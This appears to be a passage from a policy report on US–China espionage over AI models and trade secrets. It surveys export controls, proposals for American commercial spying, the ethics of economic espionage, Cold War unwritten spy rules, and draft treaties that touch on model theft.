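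The draft does not reverse China's support for open models. It exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Xie and Huang report that a company could get an automatic licence to publish listed AI technology, and could go ahead almost as soon as it reported its plans. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including sales, licences and foreign takeovers of the owner. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

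Under MOFCOM's test, the controls apply only if restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad meets that test, but keeping the model in China and answering foreign users' questions through a website, an app or a programming interface does not. This fits China's defence of distillation, because a foreign developer that collects a Chinese model's answers has, by the same test, used a service without any controlled technology leaving China.

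A government that requires a licence before a company sends a restricted model abroad plainly regards the model as valuable and transferable. It could hardly argue that a foreign agency that copied the weights had taken nothing, whether the weights were Chinese or American. But export controls apply to a model's owners rather than to thieves, so they do not commit China to refrain from stealing other countries' models.

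The second draft deals directly with theft. On 26 October MOFCOM proposed special rules against foreign entities that infringe Chinese trade secrets. These go further than China's general trade secret rules, which had already changed on 1 June, when new regulations explicitly protected data and algorithms for the first time, according to China Daily's *Data, algorithms added to trade secret regulations* (2026). The legal site China IPR regards the June regulations as an overdue modernisation of enforcement. It attributes them mainly to China's technological development and growing need to protect confidential information, and partly to foreign pressure.

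Yin (2026) reported in *China seeks input on new rules to protect trade secrets* that the draft would apply only if an infringement harms, or poses a real threat to, China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests". Because the test includes "development interests", MOFCOM could act over a commercial loss that has little to do with defence. It could investigate on its own authority, and companies or individuals could report suspected infringements to it.

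The ministry could then restrict or ban the foreign entity's trade with China and its new investments there, refuse entry to its staff, cancel their work permits and impose fines. Yicai's *商务部就《保护中国商业秘密特别规定（征求意见稿）》公开征求意见* (2026) lists a final item, "other necessary measures", which gives the ministry wide discretion. An offender that stops, removes the danger and pays compensation could ask for relief, and Chinese companies could apply for permission to keep dealing with it. These penalties would hurt a company that sells or manufactures in China but would have little effect on an intelligence agency such as the CIA.

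The proposal came a week after Washington sanctioned five Chinese companies over alleged trade secret theft, and it would give Beijing a very similar tool. MOFCOM had replied to the sanctions that the rise of Chinese AI companies had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, as reported in Securities Times' *商务部就美以窃取商业秘密为由制裁中国企业答记者问*. Yin notes that no official has called the draft a response to the sanctions. It probably wasn't written in a week, and its legal basis is older. The National Law Review describes a chapter of the Foreign Trade Law that already provides for trade sanctions over infringements, and for retaliation against countries that protect Chinese intellectual property poorly.

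### Statements and practice

American critics argue that China's conduct contradicts its promises, but most of the public evidence about AI does not establish this. Neither the Ding verdict nor the accusations over distillation show that Beijing directed anyone, and Xi's promise did not clearly cover companies acting on their own. The 2014 indictment challenges China's account more directly because it accuses five serving soldiers, though none has stood trial.

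China's denials are also hard to believe as they stand. Officials claim that the state has never stolen trade secrets, and one proven case would refute this. Clapper's position was easier to defend because he admitted to economic spying and denied only one use of the results. Chinese officials also often pair a denial with a justification. On distillation, the commerce ministry said both that the accusations were groundless and that the practice was normal. Both claims can be true, but calling the practice normal makes the denial less reassuring.

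The charge of double standards is stronger against American spying than against American complaints about distillation. The United States broke into Huawei, and a senior CIA official now publicly calls Chinese AI companies legitimate targets. This weakens Washington's standing to complain, but it is not evidence that China refrains from doing the same.

Because Chinese officials have always said that commercial theft is wrong and that China does not do it, they can promise to refrain from it without admitting to past theft, as Xi did in 2015. But the same denial makes it hard for other governments to discuss a suspected breach with China later, because its position is that none has ever occurred.

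## The view that the United States should steal company secrets too

Some former American intelligence officials want the United States to start giving American companies secrets stolen from their foreign competitors. They argue that national security now depends on commercial technology, and that a country that refuses to steal it falls behind countries that steal it.

### Turner's question

The idea that the United States should steal company secrets predates the worry about China. In the early 1970s, when Japanese competitors began to threaten American carmakers, the Nixon administration considered giving the American companies intelligence, but the president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called the plan "inappropriate". Later in the decade, Jimmy Carter's CIA director, Stansfield Turner, asked his agency about stealing secrets for companies. He recalled that his officers "did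 not see helping business as being part of their mission". David Cohen, a deputy director of the CIA under Obama and Biden, describes both episodes in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026).

Turner asked again in public in 1991, when the Cold War was ending and Japan worried American industry more than the Soviet Union did. Baker quotes him as writing, "If we spy for military security, why shouldn't we spy for economic security?" Americans had no qualms about stealing military secrets to build better weapons, and Turner saw no reason for qualms about economic secrets if economic strength mattered as much as military strength. He accepted that the United States would then have to spy on "our allies and friends with whom we compete economically", as the law professor Jack Goldsmith quotes him in Lawfare.

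The analogy is imperfect because a better fighter aircraft protects everyone in the country, while a stolen car design mainly benefits one carmaker's owners and staff. Turner's argument therefore works best for industries where a company's success makes the whole country safer, and his successors have tried to limit it to those industries.

The US government did not adopt the idea. In the summer of 1992 the Senate's intelligence committee met executives to discuss whether intelligence agencies should share information with companies, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. But Robert Gates, by then the CIA's director, had said that the agency would "not do commercial spying" and had offered only to identify foreign governments that colluded with their own companies.

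Some American allies were more willing to steal company secrets. Pierre Marion, who ran French intelligence in the early 1980s, acknowledged that President François Mitterrand had ordered his service to steal the secrets of American technology companies. According to news reports that Cohen cites, the French also hid microphones in the first-class seats of Air France jets to listen to American executives. *The Market for Spies*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reviews a book in which the journalist John Fialka describes how the FBI and CIA worked together to find French moles at IBM's headquarters. In 1996 the CIA told the Senate committee that France and Israel were spying on American companies.

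These cases show that a country can spy for its companies and remain an American ally. They are poor evidence that such spying is worthwhile, since none of these accounts shows how much French or Israeli companies gained. Atlantic Council's *Is China's economic espionage the 'most aggressive' in the world?* also recounts that in 1992 the American secretary of state warned a close ally to cut back its spying and penalised it when it ignored him. The spying then declined.

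### The case since 2025

Baker revived Turner's question in April 2025. He argues mainly that American economic policy has changed. Both parties now accept tariffs and subsidies for strategic industries such as semiconductors, electric vehicles and batteries, because they see China as a commercial as well as a military rival. A government that already subsidizes a chipmaker has little basis for objecting that sharing a stolen chip design with it would distort the market.

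Cohen adds that during much of the Cold War, most of the technology that mattered to national security came from government-sponsored work. Advances in AI, semiconductors and quantum science now come from private companies, and China is catching up in many of these fields or has overtaken the United States. Cohen concludes that the ban no longer favours the United States as it once did.

Both men also argue that American restraint is one-sided. Cohen cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which counted 224 Chinese-sponsored espionage incidents against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology. Baker writes that China passes stolen technology to about two dozen universities, which obtain Chinese patents that are then distributed to Chinese companies. He also writes that no country except the United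 States has sworn off commercial espionage. Taken literally, this contradicts his own account of the 2015 pledges, but he regards those as dead.

The incident count shows that China steals a lot, but it doesn't measure how much the United States would gain by doing the same. The gain would vary by industry. Baker cites a Bloomberg assessment that China leads the world in drones, solar panels and high-speed rail, so American manufacturers might learn a good deal from Chinese factories. The United States leads in AI, and many Chinese developers publish their weights anyway. Their remaining secrets are mostly training methods, such as ways of getting more out of fewer chips. An American company might well want those methods, but they are worth much less than what China could steal from American AI companies.

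### What Michael Ellis said

On 8 September 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology could be legitimate targets for American intelligence. *The New York Times* first reported his reasons, and the fullest account elsewhere is Herald Economy's *CIA, 중국기업까지 정보수집 대상 확대 시사…AI·반도체도 겨냥* (2026). Ellis argued that China poses a kind of economic threat that earlier rivals did not, and that under Communist Party rule it has no independent private sector like the American one. He also argued that valuable information about advanced technology is no longer found where political, military and diplomatic secrets used to be, so the CIA has to look closer to the private sector.

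News reports paraphrase the remark about legitimate targets, but they quote Ellis directly on the purpose of the spying, which he describes as informing the government. He said the agency would succeed if it had "delivered to the president and other policymakers a decisive intelligence advantage", according to *CIA Deputy Director*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence specialists. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported his call for different expertise and different targets. Neither account reports him proposing to give the results to American companies.

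Spying of this kind stays within the American rule, and it isn't new. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, said in 2000 that the United States stole secrets from foreign corporations. According to Lawfare, one reason he gave was to monitor dangerous dual-use technologies in private hands. The Diplomat's *What US Experts Get Wrong About Economic Espionage* (2015) likewise describes collecting advanced industrial designs as declared American policy. Saying so on a stage was the main novelty. *The New York Times* called the remarks "rare", and Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China to prove its relevance* (2026) quoted that description.

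The government also has its own uses for such intelligence. Officials deciding which chips to keep from China, for example, would want to know how well Chinese laboratories manage without them. In early 2025 a cheap and capable model from DeepSeek surprised American companies, and that July Ellis said that the agencies had not watched technological and economic targets well enough, according to The Washington Times (2025).

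An earlier report, Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says*, is harder to reconcile with the rule. Based on an interview in May 2025, it describes the agency's priority as helping American companies maintain "a decisive technological advantage". The quoted words are Ellis's, but "helping U.S. companies" is Axios' phrase. Even if that phrase reflects his meaning, the CIA could help companies without breaking the rule, by warning them about hackers or advising the president on export controls. Giving them a Chinese competitor's training code would break the rule, but Axios doesn't quote Ellis as proposing that.

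The ban was still in place at the end of October 2026, according to 观察者网's *CIA前高官直说了：咱们要明着偷中国技术* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *South China Morning Post* report. China's commerce ministry pointed to the ban in its September complaint, citing both PPD-28 and Executive Order 14086 and accusing Washington of ignoring its own limits. Cohen sees the wider spying on Chinese industry as a step toward the policy he wants, but he wants the government to lift the ban formally.

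A president could revoke the 2022 order quickly. One possible obstacle is that the European Union relied on the order when it agreed to let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. Baker thinks this would not matter, because European law requires the United States to list the legitimate purposes of its surveillance but not to forbid any particular one. Revoking the order would not change the separate policy against using human spies for companies, and American hackers who stole for American companies would still break the 2015 understanding.

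### Who would receive the secrets

Baker argues that only the people who will use intelligence know which secrets matter. He recalls hearing that before the first American invasion of Iraq, intelligence agencies produced piles of reports on the country's leaders, social tensions and army, but when a general about to send heavy tanks into the desert asked how deep the sand was, nobody knew. Similarly, a spy who copies a laboratory's training code probably can't tell which of its many settings is the clever one, while an engineer at a competing company might see it in an afternoon. The agencies would therefore have to work closely with the companies, which would keep telling them what was useless and what to look for next.

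Baker would limit this help to industries that China has targeted for national security reasons. To qualify, a company would have to get security clearances for its staff and buildings, pass careful cybersecurity audits, and accept limits on foreign investors. It would also need a realistic chance of beating its competitors, since otherwise the government would be wasting the secret. He expects the first customers to be defence contractors and perhaps some companies with dual-use technology.

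That first step may be smaller than it looks. Burton noted in the 1990s that defence contractors sometimes received intelligence for a particular project, such as a weapon. He did not count this as commercial spying because the contractor had already won the contract and its profit. His exception fits an AI company less well, because the company might use a stolen training method in a model for the Pentagon and then sell much the same model to other customers.

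Cohen would have American agencies steal only from companies in adversary countries (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) and share the results only within designated fields of frontier technology. He also calls for "robust rules and oversight" to preserve competition and stop anyone from using the secrets for partisan or personal ends.

Stealing only from adversaries would spare American allies, which Turner's proposal would not, but it would give up some of the most valuable secrets. Baker himself points out that the best chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and the most advanced chip manufacturing takes place in Taiwan. If the aim is to recover industries that the United States has lost, some of the most useful secrets belong to companies in friendly countries.

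Others have tried to avoid choosing recipients. A commentary on Lawfare proposed that the NSA publish trade secrets taken from companies in countries that spy on American industry. This would avoid favouritism, but American companies would gain no advantage over anyone else who read the publication, and publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model would make them available to criminals as well as competitors. *Offensive Economic Espionage?* (2013) instead proposed letting a victim steal in return once it had traced an attack to a particular state. This would limit theft to retaliation, but the victim could target "an appropriate entity" in that state, which need not be the one that stole from it.

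### Favouritism, patents and reluctant spies

Peter Chase, a former American diplomat at the German Marshall Fund, objects that corruption becomes likely once the government has something valuable to "give" to companies, and that choosing among them could become a mess, 观察者网 reports. Baker expects lobbying and politics to influence who gets the secrets, and concedes that some accusations of favouritism will be true. But he replies that governments already hand out scarce benefits, including subsidies, based on security needs.

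But a subsidy is usually public, so a company that loses one can find out who won and complain to Congress or a court. It can't complain about stolen secrets given to a competitor if it never hears about them. The problem would be acute in AI, where a handful of companies compete for the lead. If the CIA gave a Chinese training method to OpenAI and not to Anthropic, that could change which of them had the better model. Congressional committees could review the choices behind closed doors, but this would protect against abuse less than competitors do by watching one another.

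Chase's other objection concerns intellectual property. Companies disclose their secrets to governments because governments promise to protect them, and he asks who would want to apply for patents in a country known for stealing commercial technology and giving it to other companies. Patents are an imperfect example because patent offices eventually publish most applications, but applications stay confidential for a while, and regulators see plenty of business information that never becomes public. Cohen's limits would reassure a German company more than a Chinese one, but not completely, since the government could add countries to its list of adversaries.

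Intelligence officers' reluctance to spy for companies stopped Turner in the 1970s, and Baker sees it as a practical difficulty as well as a matter of pride. An officer who thinks it more honourable to brief a mid-level official than to win a company five points of market share will not serve the company well. Baker's conditions do little about this, or about the risk of corrupt officers, because they apply only to the companies that would receive the secrets. He still favours an experiment, and his case for a small one is much stronger than his case for ending the ban outright.

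### Fabre and Bellaby on the ethics

The philosopher Cécile Fabre defends some economic espionage in her book *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*. Starting from self-defence, she argues that people, companies and states have a right to keep secrets, but that they can lose that right, or something weightier can override it, when keeping the secret threatens other people's fundamental rights. A state may therefore spy on a business "whose activities threaten a state's national security", which for Fabre includes the basic well-being of its population. One of her cases is spying to find out whether an energy supplier is keeping to an agreement.

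Bellaby, in *The Ethics of Economic Espionage*, accepts the principle but thinks it justifies much less than Fabre allows. Self-defence must harm only legitimate targets, and the harm must be proportionate to the threat. He argues that economic espionage often fails the first condition because its usual purpose is to win market share from somebody else. When the victim loses sales, so do its suppliers, and the workers and investors who depend on either may suffer without having threatened anyone. Bellaby compares this with economic sanctions, which can hurt the people least responsible for a government's conduct. He adds that crime may also rise and health worsen in a town that loses a large employer.

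Bellaby overstates the point when he says that a competitive advantage necessarily relies on another party losing out. Two companies can both use a better training method, and their customers may get cheaper products. Ordinary competition also puts blameless people out of work, and few consider it wrong for that reason. Bellaby could answer that a thief, unlike an honest competitor, violates someone's rights to win and so needs a justification that extends to everyone harmed. That answer is persuasive, but it makes the wrong depend as much on the theft as on the losses spreading to others.

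Bellaby also distinguishes between collecting information to inform leaders and using it to gain an advantage, and he mostly criticises the second. Fabre's argument would readily support the CIA finding out whether a Chinese model could help attack American power stations. It would support giving the model's training recipe to an American company only if that company's lead was itself a defence against serious harm. Turner assumed something close to this for the economy as a whole, and Cohen claims it for a few technologies. The claim is plausible for AI in general, but someone would have to establish it for the particular secret and company, and the officials best placed to judge would already have decided to steal.

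## The view that unwritten rules between spy services work better than written pledges

Rival spy services sometimes limit what they do to each other without signing anything. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two American scholars of cyber conflict, think this is the better way to restrain hackers in peacetime. In *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?* (2019), they argue that explicit negotiation suits rules for armed conflict, but that below that level states form more stable expectations by watching what their rivals do and tolerate. A government can sign a pledge it means to break, but an unwritten rule exists only while both sides follow it. However, the unwritten rules of the Cold War mostly protected spies and did little to protect secrets.

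### How rivals agree without talking

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described puzzles that pairs of people had to solve without communicating. In one, each player claimed a share of $100, and both got nothing if their claims totaled more than $100. Of 40 players, 36 claimed exactly $50. In another, two commanders each had to pick a line on a map for their troops to hold, and would avoid a battle only if they picked the same line. Most players on both sides picked the river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines.

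Schelling concluded that a tacit limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. His best-known example is poison gas in the Second World War. Each side could guess that the other might settle on "no gas", but a rule such as "gas only against soldiers" would have raised questions about how much gas was allowed, where, and in what circumstances. The United States used no atomic weapons in Korea, which was a much clearer limit than using only small ones.

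Even a conspicuous limit holds only if each side can see when the other crosses it and can respond. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* includes passages from a later Schelling book in which American aircraft did not bomb China across the Yalu river and the other side did not attack American bases in Japan. Each side could easily have noticed a breach, and each had something to lose from one. Schelling also advised keeping retaliation close to the offence, because an offender who is hit in a different place or by a different method may not be able to tell what the new limits are.

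### Moscow rules

In the interview *Are Cold War Spy-Craft Norms Fading?* (Masters and Devine), CIA veteran Jack Devine said that from roughly Stalin's time, the American and Soviet services had a "gentlemen's agreement" not to attack each other physically, counterfeit each other's currency or meddle in each other's internal politics.

The ban on violence fits Schelling's account well. Killing an officer is different in kind from following him, his colleagues will notice, and both services had officers abroad who were exposed to revenge. In the late 1970s a KGB general, Oleg Kalugin, planned to have local radicals kidnap a CIA officer in Beirut. According to the Los Angeles Times' *An Extraordinary Link for Archenemies in Spying*, the KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, cancelled the plan at the last minute because he feared a war of attrition with the CIA. The story comes from a series based on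 interviews with former KGB officers who wanted to put their professionalism on record, but it does not flatter Kalugin. It is the most direct evidence that fear of retaliation in kind restrained anyone.

The ban on political meddling was much vaguer. Devine himself lists propaganda and support for opposition groups among the traditional spying techniques, and it is hard to say how much of either counts as meddling.

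Governments also had customs for dealing with spies they caught. *Shape or Deter?* (2022), by Lester Godefrey, the pen name of a British government analyst, explains that intelligence officers who pose as diplomats have immunity from prosecution, so the host country expels them, often expecting the other government to expel a similar number in return. Spies without immunity went to prison, and the two sides sometimes exchanged them.

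A disproportionate response sometimes worked better than a proportionate one. In September 1971 Britain expelled 105 Soviet officials at once, far more than in any earlier exchange of expulsions, and became a hard target for Soviet intelligence for the first time. Prisoner exchanges also had a drawback, since a government that expects to trade prisoners has a reason to take some. In 1986 the Soviet Union arrested Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist, on spying charges soon after the FBI had arrested a Soviet employee of the United Nations, and both men were free within weeks. Russia released another American journalist, Evan Gershkovich, in the large prisoner exchange of August 2024.

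An unwritten rule can also collapse because one side wrongly believes the other has broken it. So the CIA and KGB met in secret when either thought the other had gone "out of bounds", according to The Moscow Times' *For 20 Years, CIA-KGB Talked Via Back Channels*. In 1976, after the CIA's station chief in Athens was murdered, CIA officers asked the KGB in Vienna whether it was involved and warned they would not tolerate such a killing. A terrorist group had in fact killed him. In the early 1980s the two services set up the Gavrilov channel, which eventually included a secure telephone line between their headquarters. When a senior KGB officer died suddenly in Brazil in 1991, the KGB asked the CIA to look into it and accepted the answer that he had had a heart attack.

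The channel was less useful when one side needed a favour. After kidnappers seized William Buckley, the CIA's station chief in Beirut, in 1984, the KGB gave little help in finding him. The channel then languished for several years. It was busiest from 1989 to 1991, when the KGB was struggling to survive, so the channel's successes are weaker evidence of what two confident rivals would tell each other.

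### What the old rules did not protect

Sergei Skripal, a Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, moved there in the 2010 spy exchange. In March 2018 he and his daughter were poisoned with a nerve agent in England, and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. Exchanged spies were not normally targets under the old etiquette, according to *Former Russian Spook Incident Suggests the Spy Rules Are Breaking* in The Moscow Times. Godefrey thinks it far from clear that such a convention existed, but he has no doubt that the attack violated the UN Charter and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In this case the written rules gave Britain a much firmer basis for its accusation.

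The other gap, which matters more for AI, is that the Cold War rules limited how services treated each other's people but not which secrets they took. The KGB had a directorate for scientific and technical intelligence. In 1981 and 1982 a defector, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence nearly 4,000 of the directorate's documents, including a list of 250 officers posted abroad under cover to collect Western technology. Western governments responded with mass expulsions that removed many of the Soviet Union's technology spies, but neither side treated the collecting itself as off limits.

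### Hacking

American officials came close to stating an unwritten rule for hackers in June 2015, after the theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. Clapper saluted the Chinese and said that if American agencies had the same opportunity, "I don't think we'd hesitate for a minute", according to Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China 'leading suspect' in OPM breach*. Gady wrote in *How the U.S. Is Trying to Shape Norms in Cyberspace* that the Obama administration then decided not to accuse China publicly, despite convincing evidence. Godefrey suggests that Beijing could have read this as tacit acceptance of spying on governments, especially as Washington was loudly condemning commercial theft at the time.

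Clapper may not have meant to send that signal. In the same session he complained that such thefts would continue until they carried some penalty, which sounds more like frustration than consent. Other officials and many members of Congress wanted reprisals.

Later American policy made the message even less clear. Prosecutors charged Chinese hackers in 2018 with breaking into a US Navy personnel database as well as stealing from companies, and in 2020 with taking the personal data of 145 million Americans from Equifax, a credit agency. In 2021 the United States sanctioned Russia partly over the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence got into many organisations through one supplier's software. The American and British governments both judged that the hack was probably meant to collect intelligence, but they objected to its scale. Scale is a matter of degree, so a Russian officer planning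 another operation would have trouble working out how many victims the United States would accept. Godefrey doubts that scale has been a useful guide to what governments will punish.

Fischerkeller and Harknett nevertheless think that state hackers already observe one limit. In what they call agreed competition, states hack one another constantly but avoid effects equivalent to an armed attack. Fischerkeller and Harknett adapted the idea from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who wrote that enemies in an "agreed battle" can accept restrictions without fully sharing an understanding of them. They say that the rules for everything below that limit are "still in a formative phase", and that the United States has not accepted China's theft of intellectual property. They expect the rules to become clearer as American hackers keep contesting their rivals' operations.

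Joshua Rovner is more doubtful that contact will produce rules about theft. He argues in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (2019) that most state hacking is ordinary intelligence work. Services race to collect and use information, and they also undermine their rivals' institutions, sabotage their equipment, and gain access to networks they may need in a war. In his view, no mixture of threats and promises will stop a service from collecting information. But deterrence can work against a major attack on critical infrastructure such as a power grid, because such an attack takes a lot of preparation and would obviously provoke a fierce response.

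If Rovner is right, China and the United States might avoid crippling each other's AI companies but would keep copying from them. The public record supports him better than it supports hopes of a tacit ban on theft, because states have so far rarely crossed the threshold of armed attack but have never stopped collecting intelligence. One of his reasons for calm, that stealing a design is much easier than reverse-engineering it, applies poorly to AI. It holds for many training recipes, but a thief with suitable chips can run stolen weights without understanding how they work.

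### Three possible limits for AI

No government has announced an unwritten rule for the theft of AI models, so the three limits considered here are illustrations. All three are based on the assumption that the theft will continue.

The first rule would let a service copy a model but not sabotage it. This resembles Godefrey's distinction between cyber espionage and cyber attacks, and copying a model is a different kind of act from altering it. But breaches would not always be visible. A developer can detect a change to finished weights by comparing the file with a trusted copy, but may mistake subtle tampering with the training data for its own error. A developer that finds an intruder in its network also can't easily tell whether the intruder came to copy the model or to damage it later. Either country could retaliate in kind, since both have valuable models to sabotage. But Werbach (2025),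 in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, thinks neither is likely to give up the ability to disrupt an enemy's AI systems, so the most that seems plausible is restraint in peacetime.

A ban on publishing stolen weights would be as simple as the rule "no gas", and easier to monitor. The company that trained the model could download the file and compare it with its own, though it might still not know whether a state, a criminal or a disgruntled employee had released it. The larger weakness is that an American threat to publish Chinese weights in return would mean little, because leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek already publish theirs. Washington would have to retaliate in some other way, which Schelling thought harder for the other side to interpret.

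The rule might hold anyway, because a service that publishes a stolen model also gives it to its own enemies. The exception would be a government that cared more about destroying an American company's sales than about keeping the model to itself.

The remaining possible rule is that a service does not pass what it steals to third parties, such as allied governments or criminal groups. The 2015 understanding is already close to this rule where the third party is a domestic company. A complete ban on sharing would be clear, but services routinely share intelligence with allies, and a rule with exceptions for some allies would be less clear. Sharing is also very hard to detect. The victim might learn of it only if the recipient used the model carelessly, and would then struggle to show where the recipient got it. Either side could retaliate by sharing what it had stolen, but retaliation kept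 secret would not deter the offender.

These limits would reduce the damage after a theft, but they would not stop a Chinese agency from taking Anthropic's weights or an American agency from taking DeepSeek's training methods. To protect a company's commercial lead, a government would need a rule against the theft itself. But theft is hard to detect, and neither side has shown much wish to give it up.

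### Whether there is time

Unwritten rules tend to grow out of repeated contact, and AI may not allow enough time for it. The CIA and KGB had been rivals for decades before they set up the Gavrilov channel. In 2019, long after states had begun to hack one another, Fischerkeller and Harknett still described the rules for hacking as unformed. An AI model may be out of date within a year, and a company can't recover secrets stolen while two governments are learning from their mistakes. Existing rules about spying also provide little to build on. World Politics Review's *Expanding International Norms After the U.S.-China Cybertheft Agreement* calls them few, flexible and opaque.

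The best reply is that one side can sometimes set a limit by announcing it, even if the other never agrees. Schelling inferred this from another of his puzzles, in which two players would win prizes only if they picked the same letter, and each preferred a different one. One player proposed the letter R, and the referee cut off communication before the other could answer. Eight of the nine players who received the proposal picked R, because it was the only proposal both players had heard. Washington could therefore say now that it would treat publishing stolen weights as far more serious than copying them, without waiting years for a custom to develop. Devine likewise wanted American and Russian leaders to hold frank private talks about restoring some of the old rules, with retaliation in kind if the talks failed.

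The political scientist Martha Finnemore is sceptical of rules that one side announces. She points out that American preaching against commercial cyber espionage did not create a norm, and that one began to take shape only when China, Britain and other G20 states signed on. Governments may also differ from Schelling's players, who could win only by matching each other. A Chinese agency can profit from stolen weights whatever Washington has announced. That leaves open whether both powers would gain from mutual restraint. An announcement is more promising for breaches that would hurt both sides, such as publishing a model that could help terrorists build a weapon.

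Unwritten signals can also help bring about a written text. According to Godefrey, the Obama administration spent several years telling Beijing, publicly and privately, that the United States could tolerate ordinary espionage but not theft to benefit Chinese companies, and this effort culminated in the 2015 understanding.

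## The view that frontier AI needs an agreement of its own

The 2015 understanding does not cover bribery or theft for military purposes, and does not define "theft". An agreement written for AI could close these gaps, but hardly anyone has published a draft. Most proposals for AI treaties concern what states may build, and mention theft in passing or not at all.

### Adding model weights to the 2015 promise

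The simplest option would be to keep the 2015 sentence and add model weights to the business secrets it lists. Nobody appears to have published such a text. The closest proposal comes from Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, who suggested that the new US–China dialogue on AI could define "red lines" around several dangers, including "model theft". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) quote his suggestion and disagree with it in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

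Adding weights to the 2015 list would change little, because unpublished weights are already confidential business information. Each government would promise not to steal weights to help its own companies, something both already say they don't do, but could still steal them for its armed forces. Triolo's phrase would apply whatever the motive. Taken literally, it would bar the CIA from copying a Chinese company's unpublished model to study it, and bar Chinese intelligence from doing the same to OpenAI.

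MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than the talks can deliver. They think red lines might come eventually, after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. But Obama and Xi reached their 2015 understanding without waiting for trust, less than six months after Obama had authorised sanctions for stealing trade secrets by hacking. Pressure can evidently produce a promise, though a government has less reason to keep that promise once the pressure eases.

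### A duty to guard one's own models

States could also promise to protect the models on their own territory from every thief, including criminals and terrorists. The best-known argument for this is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They call for "nonproliferation to rogue actors", by analogy with efforts to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Part of this is information security, which means preventing rogue actors from getting the weights of dangerous models.

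They do not propose that the great powers stop spying on each other's AI projects. Another part of their strategy depends on that spying. They expect a state to sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance, which it could do only if it knew what the rival was building. A pledge that kept foreign agencies out of AI companies altogether would therefore weaken the deterrence they describe.

Officials have also focused on nonstate actors. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Sharing best practices is a much weaker commitment than a duty to follow them.

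A real duty to protect model weights from terrorists would require the United States to make its AI companies accept stricter security, which costs money and can slow research. China would face a harder choice because its leading developers publish their weights, and a government can't keep weights from terrorists while letting anyone download them. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict open models as a disguised attempt to hold back its AI industry. The United States also encourages open models.

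A narrower duty might avoid this objection by covering only models that would help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the United States work with China on standards for releasing model weights that pose such risks. The two governments would still have to agree on which models are that dangerous, and developers are likely to dispute the decision on any model they want to publish.

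One clear advantage of a security duty over a promise not to steal is that, if a model is stolen, the other side does not have to establish who took it before complaining that its owner guarded it badly. But the duty would not forbid theft, so a government that guarded its own models well could keep stealing its rival's.

### Theft under a treaty to limit AI

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose leaders believe that AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. They have drafted a fifteen-article treaty to stop anyone from building such AI, but none of the articles forbids stealing a model.

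Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. DeepSeek used about three times that many to train its V3 model. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. States would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. They would also ban research that makes training much more efficient.

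The draft permits some spying. Parties to arms control treaties promise not to interfere with each other's "national technical means", which are satellites and other ways of watching a rival from a distance. Scher and colleagues copy that promise but include "cyber" capabilities in their definition. A Chinese agency that broke into an American company's network to look for a forbidden training run could argue that the treaty protected it, as long as it respected general principles of international law. Copying the weights to run them in China would not count as checking compliance, but the company might not be able to tell which of the two the agency was doing.

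Inspection could also expose secrets without any hacking. Before a training run of more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a government would have to give the coalition's technical staff all the training code and data, which amount to most of the recipe for the model. The staff could also ask for copies of the model. Inspectors could not carry data out of the building, and governments "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees. But under another article, the technical staff would have to pass everything they receive to Washington and Beijing, unfiltered. That conflicts with the limit on access whenever the staff hold a copy of a model. Scher and colleagues accept that checking compliance risks leaking sensitive information.

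A halt would also change what is worth stealing. Secret training methods would lose much of their value, because training runs of more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations could use only methods on an approved list. Stolen weights would become more valuable. They now go out of date within months, but if nobody may train a better model, the best existing one would stay the best for years. The draft also lets states keep running existing models in monitored facilities. A theft clause is therefore more necessary under a treaty like this than under today's open competition. Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements to cover different parts of their scheme, and one could cover theft.

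Under the treaty, both powers would give up training more capable models, and Scher and colleagues say the United States would also give up its lead. They admit that the political will for this does not exist, so a theft clause in the treaty would have to wait. In the meantime, they sketch smaller steps. In one, Washington and Beijing would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, leaving out weights and algorithms. That exclusion is the closest they come to a rule protecting secrets between the two governments before a full treaty.

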